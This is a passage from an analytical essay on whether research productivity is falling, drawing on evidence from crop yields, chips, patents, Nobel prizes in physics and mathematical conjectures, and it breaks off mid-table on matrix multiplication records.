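| Crop | Rise in effort, seeds only | Fall in research productivity | Rise in effort with crop protection | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0-fold | 52.2-fold | 5.3-fold | 12.0-fold |
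| Soybeans | 23.4-fold | 18.7-fold | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | 10.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | none (a rise of about two-thirds) |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 11.7-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold |

Corn's research productivity fell by a larger factor than its research effort rose, because the percentage growth rate of its yields more than halved. Cotton's yield growth rate nearly tripled, which outweighed the increase in research effort when that effort includes crop protection research. By that measure, cotton is an exception to the claim that research productivity has fallen everywhere.

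Bloom and colleagues used growth in total factor productivity (TFP) as the outcome for the whole American economy. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or by about 5 percent a year. At that rate, research effort has to double roughly every 13 years to keep growth steady.

Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the growth in research effort. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two. If research productivity had stayed constant, an economy that grew by 1.5 percent a year in the 1930s would now be growing by about 35 percent a year. Even large errors in the growth statistics could not explain that difference.

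The measure of effort includes spending on software, music, books and films, which is not research in the usual sense, and leaves out foreign research that American companies use. Bloom and colleagues accept that others could improve the measure, but argue that reasonable changes wouldn't alter the basic result.

They also looked at publicly traded companies. Research productivity, measured by growth in outcomes such as sales, fell in more than 85 percent of them, by an average of about 10 percent a year.

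### Why chips have the lowest β

To measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, Bloom and colleagues divide the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the outcome, which gives β if λ is 1. The yearly fall alone isn't enough, because some fields advance much faster than others.

| Outcome | Yearly fall in research productivity | Yearly growth of outcome | β | Researchers needed for the same percentage growth after the outcome doubles |
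|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% | 35% | 0.2 | 15% more |
| American TFP | 5.1% | 1.5% | 3.4 | 11 times as many |
| Crop yields | about 5% | about 1.3% | about 4 | 16 times as many |

The crop row is a rough calculation based on average yields, which about doubled between 1960 and 2015. Estimates for single crops would vary widely, and cotton's would be negative if crop protection were included.

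Research productivity fell by a larger percentage per year in chips than in the whole economy, but only because chip density doubled more than twenty times. Each doubling made the next only slightly harder, which Bloom and colleagues suggest is why companies kept investing so heavily in chips. A steep yearly fall in research productivity can therefore be a sign that research in a field is profitable.

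### Percentages or amounts

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), the writer Alexey Guzey and four co-authors object that the result for Moore's law depends on whether growth is measured in percentages or in number of transistors. The number of transistors on a chip was growing about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. By that measure, each researcher was about 64,000 times as productive, instead of one-eighteenth as productive. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also questions the use of percentages as the benchmark.

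Guzey and colleagues also point out that Bloom and colleagues changed the unit between cases. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life because life expectancy had risen linearly, but they measured crop progress in percentages, although yields had also risen linearly. If analysts always choose the unit in which past progress looks steady, measured research output will be constant by construction. Measured research productivity will then fall whenever the number of researchers rises, even if ideas have not become harder to find.

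Bloom and colleagues replied that they focused on exponential growth because it underlies rising living standards. They said that if some outcomes grow only linearly while research effort grows exponentially, exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve.

The crop data support this reply. Corn yields rose by a fairly steady number of bushels a year while seed research grew 23-fold, so the yearly gain per researcher fell about 23-fold in bushels and 52-fold in percentage terms. American TFP has also risen by a roughly constant amount each year since the 1930s, so research productivity fell in both absolute and percentage terms. Of these cases, only Moore's law gives the opposite result when the unit changes.

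### Harder ideas or less effective researchers

Guzey and colleagues also show how Moore's law could produce the opposite result even in percentage terms. They start from the 18-fold rise in researchers and make four adjustments:

- Counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise to 8-fold.
- If half of that research now goes into other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is 4-fold.
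- If the most talented engineers have moved to software, so that the average chip researcher produces a quarter as many ideas, there is no rise at all.
- If older, more bureaucratic companies make it twice as hard to produce ideas and get them into production, the number needed has halved.

Only the first adjustment uses a measured figure, which comes from Bloom and colleagues. Guzey and colleagues offer the others as assumptions, and find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. The adjustments show that the estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, but they don't provide a better one.

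Adjusting for talent and bureaucracy also changes the question from whether each researcher achieves less to whether ideas are harder to find. If talented engineers left or companies became slower, each remaining researcher did achieve less, even if ideas were no harder to find. This distinction matters for policy because governments can change how laboratories work more easily than they can find easier problems.

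Bloom and colleagues say dividing spending by wages already allows for talent, since less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total. Guzey and colleagues answer that pay varies far less than ability. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about 1.2 times the average for male graduates. If many people like him left chip research, spending would overstate the effort that remained. One engineer's pay can't show how large the error is, but the wage correction assumes a close link between pay and ability, which Bloom and colleagues did not test.

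### Whether new fields make up for old ones

Research on any single technology may get harder while new technologies keep progress going, as transistors did when vacuum tubes reached their limits. Guzey and colleagues argue that Bloom and colleagues' case studies therefore can't show whether ideas in general are getting harder to find.

Bloom and colleagues chose the case studies to answer an objection from some growth theorists, who had argued that the number of products grows with the economy, so total research could rise while the number of researchers per product stayed the same. Research productivity would then appear to fall in national statistics even though it was constant for each product. Research effort rose 18-fold for chips and 23-fold for corn, which is strong evidence against this argument.

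Bloom and colleagues use national figures to account for new fields. If new product lines fully made up for falling research productivity in old ones, the 23-fold rise in research effort should have raised economic growth, but it did not. Their argument for the whole economy therefore depends on total factor productivity (TFP), which Guzey and colleagues say nobody should use to measure innovation. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, although the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16 percent. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its real GDP per person had doubled.

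These examples show that forces other than invention can dominate TFP for a decade, and in Italy for half a century. They cast doubt on the exact size of the fall in research productivity and on any β that economists calculate from TFP. But they don't make it plausible that research productivity stayed constant, because the missing American growth would have to be enormous.

Research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, but the timing of the fall supports the writer Jason Crawford's point that harder ideas don't by themselves imply stagnation. Research productivity fell about 5-fold before the 1960s, while American productivity was growing quickly, and 8-fold over the longer period since. The yearly rate of decline was much the same before and after growth slowed, so the decline can't by itself explain why growth slowed after 1970.

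Romer has since given up the assumption of constant research productivity. In a 2018 interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, he said that growth models need some form of diminishing returns, as Charles Jones had argued.

### Patents per dollar of research

Fort and colleagues try to locate the decline by asking separately whether companies get fewer ideas from their research and whether each idea produces less growth. They use patents to represent ideas.

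They matched patents to the Census Bureau's records of American private-sector companies from 1977 to 2021, so their sample includes the small and unlisted companies that studies of listed firms miss. Listed companies' share of American patents in their data fell from 63 to 55 percent, so those studies cover a shrinking part of invention. Growth in sales per worker was roughly flat over the period while research spending almost tripled, which is the same pattern that Bloom and colleagues found.

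But patents per dollar of research, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level, although among listed companies alone they ended slightly below where they started. To allow for quality, Fort and colleagues also counted citations from other companies' patents in the first five years, and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures rose relative to research spending, although breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell before starting to recover.

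They next compared each company with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a company that spent 10 percent more on research typically obtained about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the figure was 4.6 percent. Extra research spending seems to have become more effective at producing patents. But this is a correlation, and a promising new technology could lead a company both to spend more and to patent more.

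Fort and colleagues also looked for a general decline in patenting that research spending didn't explain, and found a clear one in only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis. One of those two uses the most familiar measures, patent grants and research spending, and it shows total patents growing much more slowly than research spending alone would have predicted. The evidence that patents became easier to obtain is therefore less uniform than the count of 2 in 18 suggests.

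The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. Between 1977 and 1982, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at companies whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. Fort and colleagues separately divided the growth in patenting companies' total sales into parts associated with patents, employment and everything else.

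| Period | Growth in sales | Patents | Employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

The figures are percentage points over five years, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The peak of 1987 to 1992 is partly an error, because the sales data began to cover finance in 1992.

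Patents account for about a quarter of the growth over the four decades. The part that neither patents nor employment explains was lowest in the first period. It then rose, but has fallen since the 1980s and turned negative after 2007. The paper's title is based on this decline, which depends on starting the comparison after the early 1980s.

Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may now spread less easily between companies. The largest companies' share of breakthrough patents recovered from 59 percent in the 1990s to about 70 percent, perhaps because they have become better at keeping their ideas from rivals. Some growth may also have moved abroad, where the data would miss it because they cover only sales by American establishments. Fort and colleagues don't test these explanations, so their study doesn't establish why growth weakened.

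### Whether a patent is a constant unit

Both studies can be right because they count ideas differently. In a hypothetical industry, 100 researchers add 100 patents to a stock of 1,000. Later, 200 researchers add 300 patents to a stock of 10,000. Each researcher now produces 1.5 times as many patents, as in Fort and colleagues' data. But the stock grows by 3 percent instead of 10, so percentage growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of almost seven.

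This can't be the whole explanation, because Fort and colleagues report that the percentage growth rate of the national stock of patents has been rising. If every patent raised productivity by the same percentage, more patents should have meant faster growth. Either the average patent now adds less, or something else is holding growth back.

There are good reasons to doubt that a patent has always represented the same amount of knowledge. The Patent Office changes how it grants patents, and companies sometimes file them to block competitors. The industries involved have also changed, and software patents and engine patents aren't obviously equivalent. Manufacturers produced 73 percent of breakthrough patents in the 1970s and 12 percent in the 2010s, when software, telecommunications and other information companies produced 37 percent.

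Fort and colleagues answer that if patents had become worse, the link between patents and company growth should have weakened. That link is their best evidence on quality, but it measures how much a patent helps its owner. A patent that keeps competitors out can raise the owner's sales while slowing everyone else down. Citation counts are also an imperfect measure, because more new patents produce more citations even if the older patents are no more important. Patent data also omit trade secrets and much basic science, where ideas might be getting harder to find without affecting these figures.

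### Estimating λ and β

Economists estimate λ and β by fitting the idea production function to records of effort and progress. Rising effort raises the percentage growth rate and accumulated knowledge lowers it, so λ and β must together account for how that rate changed.

For the American economy, effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, TFP grew by 1.5 percent, and the TFP growth rate itself shrank by about 0.8 percent of its value each year. The exponents must therefore satisfy:

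4.3λ − 1.5β = −0.8

This gives a β of 3.4 if λ is 1, 2.7 if λ is 3/4, and 2.0 if λ is 1/2. All three pairs fit these long-run averages equally well, because effort and knowledge rose together. Economists often set λ to 1 and report the β that follows, but steady trends can't show whether this choice is right.

To separate the exponents, economists need periods when research effort departs from its trend. If effort suddenly doubled and growth doubled soon afterwards, λ would be close to 1. If growth then faded as knowledge accumulated, economists could estimate β from how quickly it faded. Real data are much less clear, because research may take decades to affect productivity and a recession can change TFP for reasons unrelated to ideas. Governments and companies also tend to spend more when a field looks promising, which makes research seem more effective than it is. These problems help explain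 why Erdil and colleagues often found that models using any available measure of effort predicted progress no better than models that left effort out.

The estimate of β also depends on the choice of data. With λ at 1, the 8-fold and 347-fold counts for Moore's law imply values of β from about 0.14 to 0.39. If companies became slower, that would also raise the measured β, as longer training does.

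Fort and colleagues add a more basic criticism. The equation treats β as constant, but economists can always match the data by choosing a different β for each industry and period. A value that fits one period may therefore fit the next poorly. This is a particular problem for forecasts of AI-driven acceleration, which require separate values for λ and β and apply them to increases in effort far larger than any on record.

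### What would settle the dispute

Researchers would get better evidence if they chose a measure of ideas before looking at the trend. Guzey and colleagues propose studying each field closely enough to identify its actual ideas. In chipmaking, engineers could list the changes that made each generation of chips possible, estimate how much each change contributed, and count the people who worked on it. If equally able people needed more and more work to make similar contributions, ideas would be getting harder to find in the ordinary sense.

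Large changes in funding unrelated to a field's prospects would help to separate λ from β. Economists have already used such changes to study how research grants affect patents. To estimate β, they would also have to follow the same fields for decades and measure outcomes such as costs or yields.

Fort and colleagues' explanation needs to be tested with evidence on how ideas spread. If barriers between companies caused the slowdown, companies that can easily use others' inventions should still be growing quickly, and those that can't should have fallen behind. If new ideas add less than they used to, growth should have slowed in both groups.

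## Physics: judging discoveries by prizes and by experts

Most discoveries in physics have no measurable outcome like chip density or corn yields, so people who compare decades of physics have relied on Nobel prizes and the opinions of physicists.

### A tournament of discoveries

Collison, a software entrepreneur, and Nielsen, a physicist and computer scientist, published their survey in *The Atlantic* in 2018. In the extract reprinted in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, they report that 93 physicists from leading departments compared 1,370 pairs of prize-winning discoveries, choosing the one in each pair that had contributed more to scientific understanding. Collison and Nielsen dated each discovery by when it was made rather than when it won a prize.

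A decade's score is the probability that a judge would prefer a random discovery from that decade to a random one from another decade. If discoveries from the 1920s appeared in 300 comparisons and won 195 of them, the decade would score 65 percent. The scores are relative, so one decade's score can rise only if others fall.

The first decade scored poorly, partly because its discoveries included a better way of lighting lighthouses and buoys. Scores were highest from the 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists created quantum mechanics. Paul Dirac said that in those years "even second-rate physicists could make first-rate discoveries", a remark that Collison and Nielsen quote and UnHerd repeats. Scores then fell, recovered in the 1960s and fell again, in line with the declining disruption scores of papers in the physical sciences.

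The early peak is more reliable than the recovery of the 1960s because it covers three decades rather than one. If the pairs were spread evenly across the survey's nine decades, each decade would appear about 300 times, giving its score a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. But each decade has only about ten prizes, so one or two outstanding discoveries could lift its score however many physicists took part.

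Chemists and medical researchers answered differently, rating discoveries in their fields from the second half of the century above those from the first, with no obvious trend within the second half, according to New Things Under the Sun. Collison and Nielsen concluded that science produces its most important breakthroughs "at a near-constant rate", but at a much higher cost per breakthrough, in a passage quoted by Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science*. The survey can't establish that rate by itself, because it measures only how good the winning discoveries were, and the number of prizes hardly changes from one decade to the next.

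### A bigger field and the same number of prizes

A single yearly prize can't show how many discoveries physicists make, but it can still reflect the field's growth, because a bigger field should produce better winners. Suppose that physicists make 1,000 discoveries in one decade and 2,000 in a later one, with the same mix of important and minor work, and that the committee honours the best ten from each. The winners would come from the top 1 percent of discoveries in the earlier decade and the top 0.5 percent in the later one. About half the earlier winners would then rank below all the later ones, and the other half would be evenly matched with them. Judges comparing a random winner from each decade would prefer the later one about 75 percent of the time. If the later decade had 10,000 discoveries, they would prefer its winner about 95 percent of the time.

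Growth on that scale has happened in astronomy, where the number of people publishing papers rose about tenfold in fifty years, according to Slate Star Codex. Flat scores in chemistry and medicine therefore suggest that important discoveries did not multiply along with researchers. Those scores fit Rescher's law, which predicts a constant number of first-rate discoveries per decade. The falling scores in physics suggest a declining number.

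This reasoning assumes that the committee can find the best work in the whole field, which has become harder. Gingras and Wallace (2008), in *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners*, found that between 1901 and 1945 laureates' citation rankings peaked, on average, at about the time of their award. For 1971 to 2007 they found no such peak, as Physics World reports, and attributed this to science splitting into specialities. If the committee in effect picks the best of one speciality each year, a larger field with more specialities needn't produce better winners. That could explain flat scores in a growing field, but it is a less convincing explanation for falling scores, unless physics split up faster than it grew.

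### Three winners at most

No more than three living people can share a Nobel Prize. John Ioannidis, who studies how research works, suggests in Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* that this limit may affect which discoveries win, because a committee can't always identify three people responsible. Ernest Rutherford was the only author of his 1911 paper on the atomic nucleus, but the two 2012 papers announcing the Higgs boson had roughly a thousand authors each.

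The physics committee has honoured large projects by choosing their leaders. Three people shared the 2017 prize for detecting gravitational waves, and Francis Halzen alone received the 2026 prize for work at IceCube, a neutrino detector that a large international team built into the Antarctic ice. The prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists who had predicted the particle in the 1960s, not to the experimenters who found it in 2012. Dating that prize by the prediction moves the discovery back almost fifty years. The limit on winners may therefore make recent physics look weaker, but probably by only a few discoveries.

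### The advantage of being in the textbooks

Physicists may rate the discoveries of quantum mechanics highly because they learned about them as students. Later discoveries have also had less time to prove useful. But chemists and medical researchers learn from textbooks too, and they rated discoveries from the second half of the century more highly. And physicists did not give high ratings to the first decade, even though its discoveries were familiar and the oldest in the survey.

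Physics courses may depend more on old discoveries than courses in other sciences, so the bias could still be larger in physics. Comparing the survey with judgements physicists made in, say, 1960 would separate lasting importance from accumulated fame.

### Longer waits for the prize

The prizes contain another sign of change, which doesn't depend on the survey. Before the 1970s, about 90 percent of awards in the three sciences went to work less than twenty years old. By 2015 the share was close to 50 percent, as New Things Under the Sun calculates. Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, give separate figures for each science:

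| Science | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

The delay between discovery and prize in physics grew by about 1.2 percent a year, which doubles it every 58 years. If the trends continued, the average age of physics laureates would exceed the average lifespan by the end of this century. The trends can't continue that far, because the committee doesn't award prizes posthumously.

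Either a shortage or a surplus of good new work would lengthen the delay between discovery and prize. If physicists made two worthy discoveries a year and the committee honoured one, in order of discovery, the wait would grow by six months every year. The astrophysicist Martin Rees favours the surplus explanation. Quoted in *Science Is Running Out of Things to Discover* (Horgan 2014), he describes "a growing backlog of potential winners", though he concedes that particle physics may be in a lull.

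Becattini and colleagues argue that general changes, such as longer training, should have affected all the sciences about equally, so the especially fast growth in the delay between discovery and Nobel Prize in physics points to a shortage of breakthroughs. Later figures weaken that argument. By 2023, chemistry had the longest average delay over the previous decade, at 30 years, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*. Yet chemists in the survey had seen no decline in the quality of discoveries after 1950, so long delays can evidently occur without one.

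Their other argument is better. If breakthroughs were as common as ever, then as science grew, it should also have produced more exceptional ones, which the committee would honour quickly. The committee still does this for exceptional work. The detection of gravitational waves won after two years, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR after eight. A backlog of good discoveries doesn't explain why such quick awards have become rare.

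### Discoveries made since 1990

In 2018 Collison and Nielsen wrote that "just three" discoveries made since 1990 had won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and called this suggestive. More have won since, and their count looks low. The table dates each discovery by its observation or experiment.

| Finding | Year | Prize | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose–Einstein condensate, a quantum state of a very cold gas | 1995 | 2001 | 6 |
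| Planet orbiting a Sun-like star | 1995 | 2019 | 24 |
| Accelerating expansion of the universe | 1998 | 2011 | 13 |
| Neutrinos changing from one type to another | 1998 | 2015 | 17 |
| Measured light pulses lasting attoseconds (billionths of a billionth of a second) | 2001 | 2023 | 22 |
| Isolation of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick | 2004 | 2010 | 6 |
| High-energy neutrinos from distant space | 2013 | 2026 | 13 |
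| Gravitational waves | 2015 | 2017 | 2 |

Five of these discoveries had already won a Nobel Prize by 2018. The count can fall to three only under a stricter rule for dating or selecting discoveries. The 2026 prize shows how much the dating rule matters, since it came 38 years after the idea for the detector but 13 years after the detection. Halzen sketched the IceCube detector in 1988 (Fattaruso, 2026, *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Construction ran from 2004 to 2011, and within two years IceCube had detected 28 high-energy cosmic neutrinos (NDTV, 2026, *Nobel Prize 2026*).

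The committee still often honours work from before 1990. The 2021 prize partly recognised Syukuro Manabe's climate models from the 1960s, and the 2025 prize recognised experiments from the 1980s on quantum effects in electric circuits. The scarcity of prizes for work since 1990 is therefore real, but it was partly due to the delay between a discovery and its prize, and it is weaker evidence of decline now than it was in 2018.

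populscience (2025) selects five of the newer prizes as the most important, those for gravitational waves, cosmic acceleration, the Higgs boson, the condensate and the neutrino result. Experimenters obtained all five results after 1990. But gravitational waves, the Higgs boson and the condensate confirmed predictions that were roughly 50 to 100 years old, so much of the credit for the ideas belongs to earlier decades.

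### Discoveries that can happen only once

Once someone finds the basic laws of a subject, no equally basic laws are left for others to find. The physicist Richard Feynman, quoted in Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*, compared this to the discovery of America, since "you only discover it once". The survey's result can still be right, but scores can fall without physicists becoming less able or their institutions less effective. Researchers in a field may learn more every decade and still never again find anything as important as its foundations.

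The science writer John Horgan takes this idea furthest. In his 1996 book *The End of Science*, he argued that research would bring no more great revolutions, only "incremental, diminishing returns". In his view, physicists have already explained so much of reality that further great discoveries are hard to make, and theories that go further, such as string theory, lack evidence. He called the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating the one exception among recent prizes, though even that had not yet led to a new theory.

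Albert Michelson made a similar claim in 1894, at the dedication of a physics laboratory in Chicago. He said physicists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws and facts, and suggested looking for future truths in the sixth decimal place. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year. The electron, the quantum and special relativity followed by 1905. Michelson had helped produce one of the clues in an 1887 experiment that failed to detect the ether, the substance supposed to carry light.

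Horgan's claim has held up much better. Thirty years after his book, physicists still have no confirmed theory to replace the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles and forces other than gravity. But they do have unexplained observations, as Michelson did. Neutrinos change type, so they must have mass, which the original Standard Model didn't allow, and nobody knows why the universe's expansion is accelerating. A long lull is also a poor guide to what comes next. Scientific American's *It’s the End of Fundamental Physics... Again* lists hypothetical Nobel prizes for 1700 to 1800, few of which would have matched Newton's discoveries, yet relativity followed about a century later.

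The lull has at least two possible explanations. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder believes that there is more to discover and that theorists in her field use flawed methods. If she is right, better reasoning could help, whether it came from people or from computers, which Stephen Hawking suggested in 1980 might take over theoretical physics altogether. Another possibility is that existing instruments cannot detect the missing evidence, in which case theorists will need new instruments however well they reason.

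### Instruments that need no judges

Physicists can also track how well their instruments perform, though the rate of improvement depends on which quantity they measure. If a gravitational-wave detector's range doubles, the volume of space it covers grows eightfold. A series of measurements can also end because it succeeded. Measurements of the speed of light became steadily more precise until 1983, when metrologists fixed its value and used it to define the metre.

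Colliders, which smash particles together at high energies to reveal new ones, provide a longer series of data. The table lists the highest-energy machines for protons and antiprotons over time.

| Collider | Date | Collision energy (billion electronvolts) | Length of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersecting Storage Rings, CERN | early 1970s | 62 | 0.9 km |
| Super Proton Synchrotron, CERN | 1981 | 540 | 6.9 km |
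| Tevatron, Fermilab | 1987 | 1,800 | 6.3 km |
| Large Hadron Collider, CERN | 2010 | 7,000 | 27 km |
| Large Hadron Collider, CERN | 2015 | 13,000 | 27 km |
| Large Hadron Collider, CERN | 2022 | 13,600 | 27 km |

Collision energy doubled about every three years until 1987, but only about every twelve years between 1987 and 2022. The average yearly gain still roughly tripled, from about 115 to 340 billion electronvolts, so growth was faster than linear but slower than exponential. Nearly all the gain after 1987 came in two jumps, and energy rose by less than 5 percent after 2015.

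The Large Hadron Collider reached much higher energies than the first hadron collider, but it needed a ring nearly 30 times as long, stronger magnets and far larger teams. Higher energy also does not translate directly into knowledge. The collider's most famous result was the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted almost half a century before.

Counting new chemical elements comes closer to counting findings, and Slate Star Codex describes their growth as linear. Between 1940 and 2010, researchers made all 26 elements from 93 to 118, a little under four per decade. Each discovery came to require far more effort. An alchemist found phosphorus in the seventeenth century by studying his own urine. For element 117, researchers made berkelium in Tennessee, shipped it to Russia, mounted it on titanium film and bombarded it with a rare form of calcium. Scientists in several countries then searched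 the data for signs of atoms that had lasted a few milliseconds.

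## Mathematics: conjectures, proofs and algorithms

Physicists increasingly need expensive machines to test their ideas, so it is hard to tell whether physics has slowed because good ideas are scarce or because experiments cost more. Mathematics is a cleaner test because mathematicians don't need laboratories. Their results also accumulate, since a correct proof stays correct and later mathematicians can use it without repeating the work. But theorems differ enormously in importance, so counting them, like counting papers, is a poor way to measure progress.

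### How long conjectures stay open

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe may be true but have not proved. In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved each one. It updated the list in 2020, and *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports the results.

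Many of the conjectures were still open, so nobody knows how long they will stay that way. Leaving them out would make mathematicians seem to resolve conjectures faster than they do, so the group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

Suppose a list contains ten conjectures. Mathematicians proved one after 20 years and another after 50. Of the eight still open, two are 30 years old and six are more than 50 years old. The estimate counts each open conjecture only up to its current age. All ten count at 20 years, when one is proved, so nine-tenths remain open. Only seven count at 50 years, when another is proved and six remain open. The estimated share still open after 50 years is therefore 9/10 × 6/7, or 77 percent.

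An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the group's data closely. On that curve, a conjecture has about a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved in any given year, and mathematicians resolve about 45 percent of conjectures within a century. A conjecture that has been open for 200 years has the same 45 percent chance of being resolved over the next century as a new one.

If that chance stayed constant while the profession grew, each mathematician contributed less towards resolving any given conjecture. With 100 conjectures always open, mathematicians would settle one about every 20 months. A profession of 1,000 people would need about 1,700 years of combined work per resolution, and a profession of 10,000 would need about 17,000. Progress would be linear, but each resolution would take more work as the profession grew. If the number of open conjectures also grew tenfold, however,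 the number of resolutions per mathematician would stay the same.

The curve can't show whether the yearly chance stayed constant over time, because it is plotted against the age of conjectures instead of the date. It combines problems that were 50 years old in 1750 with problems that were 50 years old in 1990, when far more people could work on them.

Conjectures also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a 2 percent chance of being resolved each year and the rest have a 0.2 percent chance. The average chance starts at 1.1 percent but falls below 0.5 percent after a century, because most of the conjectures still open are hard ones. A constant average chance could therefore mean that growing effort has offset the increasing difficulty of the remaining conjectures.

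Bergal also lists several biases in the sample. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short, but especially hard conjectures may become more famous, which would make the estimate too long. Recently solved conjectures are probably easier to remember, and the latter hundred years contain few data points. Another likely bias is that a conjecture proved within a year or two becomes known as a theorem, so it may never enter such a list.

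The estimate may also be out of date, since AI has helped settle well-known problems such as the Jacobian conjecture (Fortune, 2026).

### Hilbert's problems

In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 unsolved problems for the new century. He chose them in advance, so the list avoids the bias towards problems that became famous because someone solved them. The table gives the nine problems with the clearest dates of resolution.

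| Problem | Question | Year | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Can one always cut up a polyhedron and rebuild it as any other of equal volume? | 1900 | No |
| 17 | Are rational functions that are never negative sums of squares? | 1927 | Yes |
| 7 | Are numbers such as 2^√2 transcendental, meaning that they solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients? | 1934 | Yes |
| 5 | Are certain continuous groups of symmetries automatically smooth? | 1952 | Yes |
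| 19 | Do certain optimisation problems always have smooth solutions? | 1957 | Yes |
| 14 | Do certain algebraic systems always have a finite description? | 1959 | No |
| 10 | Can one procedure decide whether any polynomial equation has whole-number solutions? | 1970 | No |
| 21 | Do linear differential equations of a certain kind exist for every prescribed pattern of behaviour? | 1989 | No |
| 18 | Three questions about symmetry, tiling and packing spheres | 1998 | Last part settled by a computer-assisted proof |

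Mathematicians settled one of these in the first quarter of the century, two in the second, four in the third and two in the last. That is consistent with a steady rate, but nine cases are too few to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

The number of Hilbert's problems that have been solved depends on what counts as a solution. A strict count gives ten, including the twentieth, which mathematicians settled gradually. Two problems are too vague to have a definite solution, and two remain largely open, including the eighth, which contains the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. The other nine have partial or disputed answers. If open problems have a half-life of 117 years, about nine of the 21 clearer ones should have been settled by 2000. The strict count is close to this, but including the partial and disputed answers would bring the count to nineteen.

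The continuum hypothesis, Hilbert's first problem, shows why people disagree about whether a problem has been solved. It concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel showed by 1940 that the standard axioms of mathematics can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it. Some mathematicians accept this as the answer, while others hope that new axioms will decide the question.

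Even a solution date that seems firm can change. Josip Plemelj published a positive solution to Hilbert's twenty-first problem in 1908, and mathematicians accepted it for about 80 years until Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample. Thomas Hales announced his proof for the eighteenth problem in 1998, but the referees could not fully check its computer calculations, and his team completed a formal verification only in 2014.

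The problems also differ greatly in size, but a count gives them equal weight. Max Dehn solved the third within months, while the eighth, which contains three famous problems, is still unsolved. The list's fame attracted talented people to its problems, so the rate at which they were solved may not be typical.

### More papers

The number of mathematics papers has grown much faster than the number of solutions to Hilbert's problems. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that about 840 papers appeared in 1870 and about 50,000 a year by the mid-1990s, a doubling roughly every 21 years.

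As in science generally, growth in the number of papers is weak evidence of exponential progress, because a larger profession writes more papers. Wagner-Döbler found that in nineteenth-century mathematics the number of theorems kept pace with effort, but the number of first-rate contributors did not. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Timothy Gowers worries that AI could widen this gap, producing an enormously larger literature that no human community truly understands.

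A branch of mathematics can also produce a major advance after its literature stops growing exponentially. Price found that exponential growth in the number of papers on determinants and matrices ended around 1880, but one of the most surprising discoveries about matrices came in 1969.

### Matrix multiplication

That discovery concerned an algorithm, a step-by-step method of calculation. Algorithms let people measure progress in mathematics by counting the steps each method takes.

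A matrix is a grid of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications, because the answer has *n*² entries and each requires *n* multiplications. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω (omega), is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because any method must produce all *n*² entries.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be split into a 2-by-2 grid of smaller matrices, so he could apply the method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks. Doubling the matrix's width *n* then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, which lowers the exponent of *n* in the operation count from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

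*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the later records up to early October 2026. OpenAI then lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25, in a preprint dated 2 October. The last column below shows what each change would save when *n* is one million, if every method had the same fixed overheads.

| Period | Best known exponent at start | Best known exponent at end | Reduction in steps |
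|---|---|---|---|
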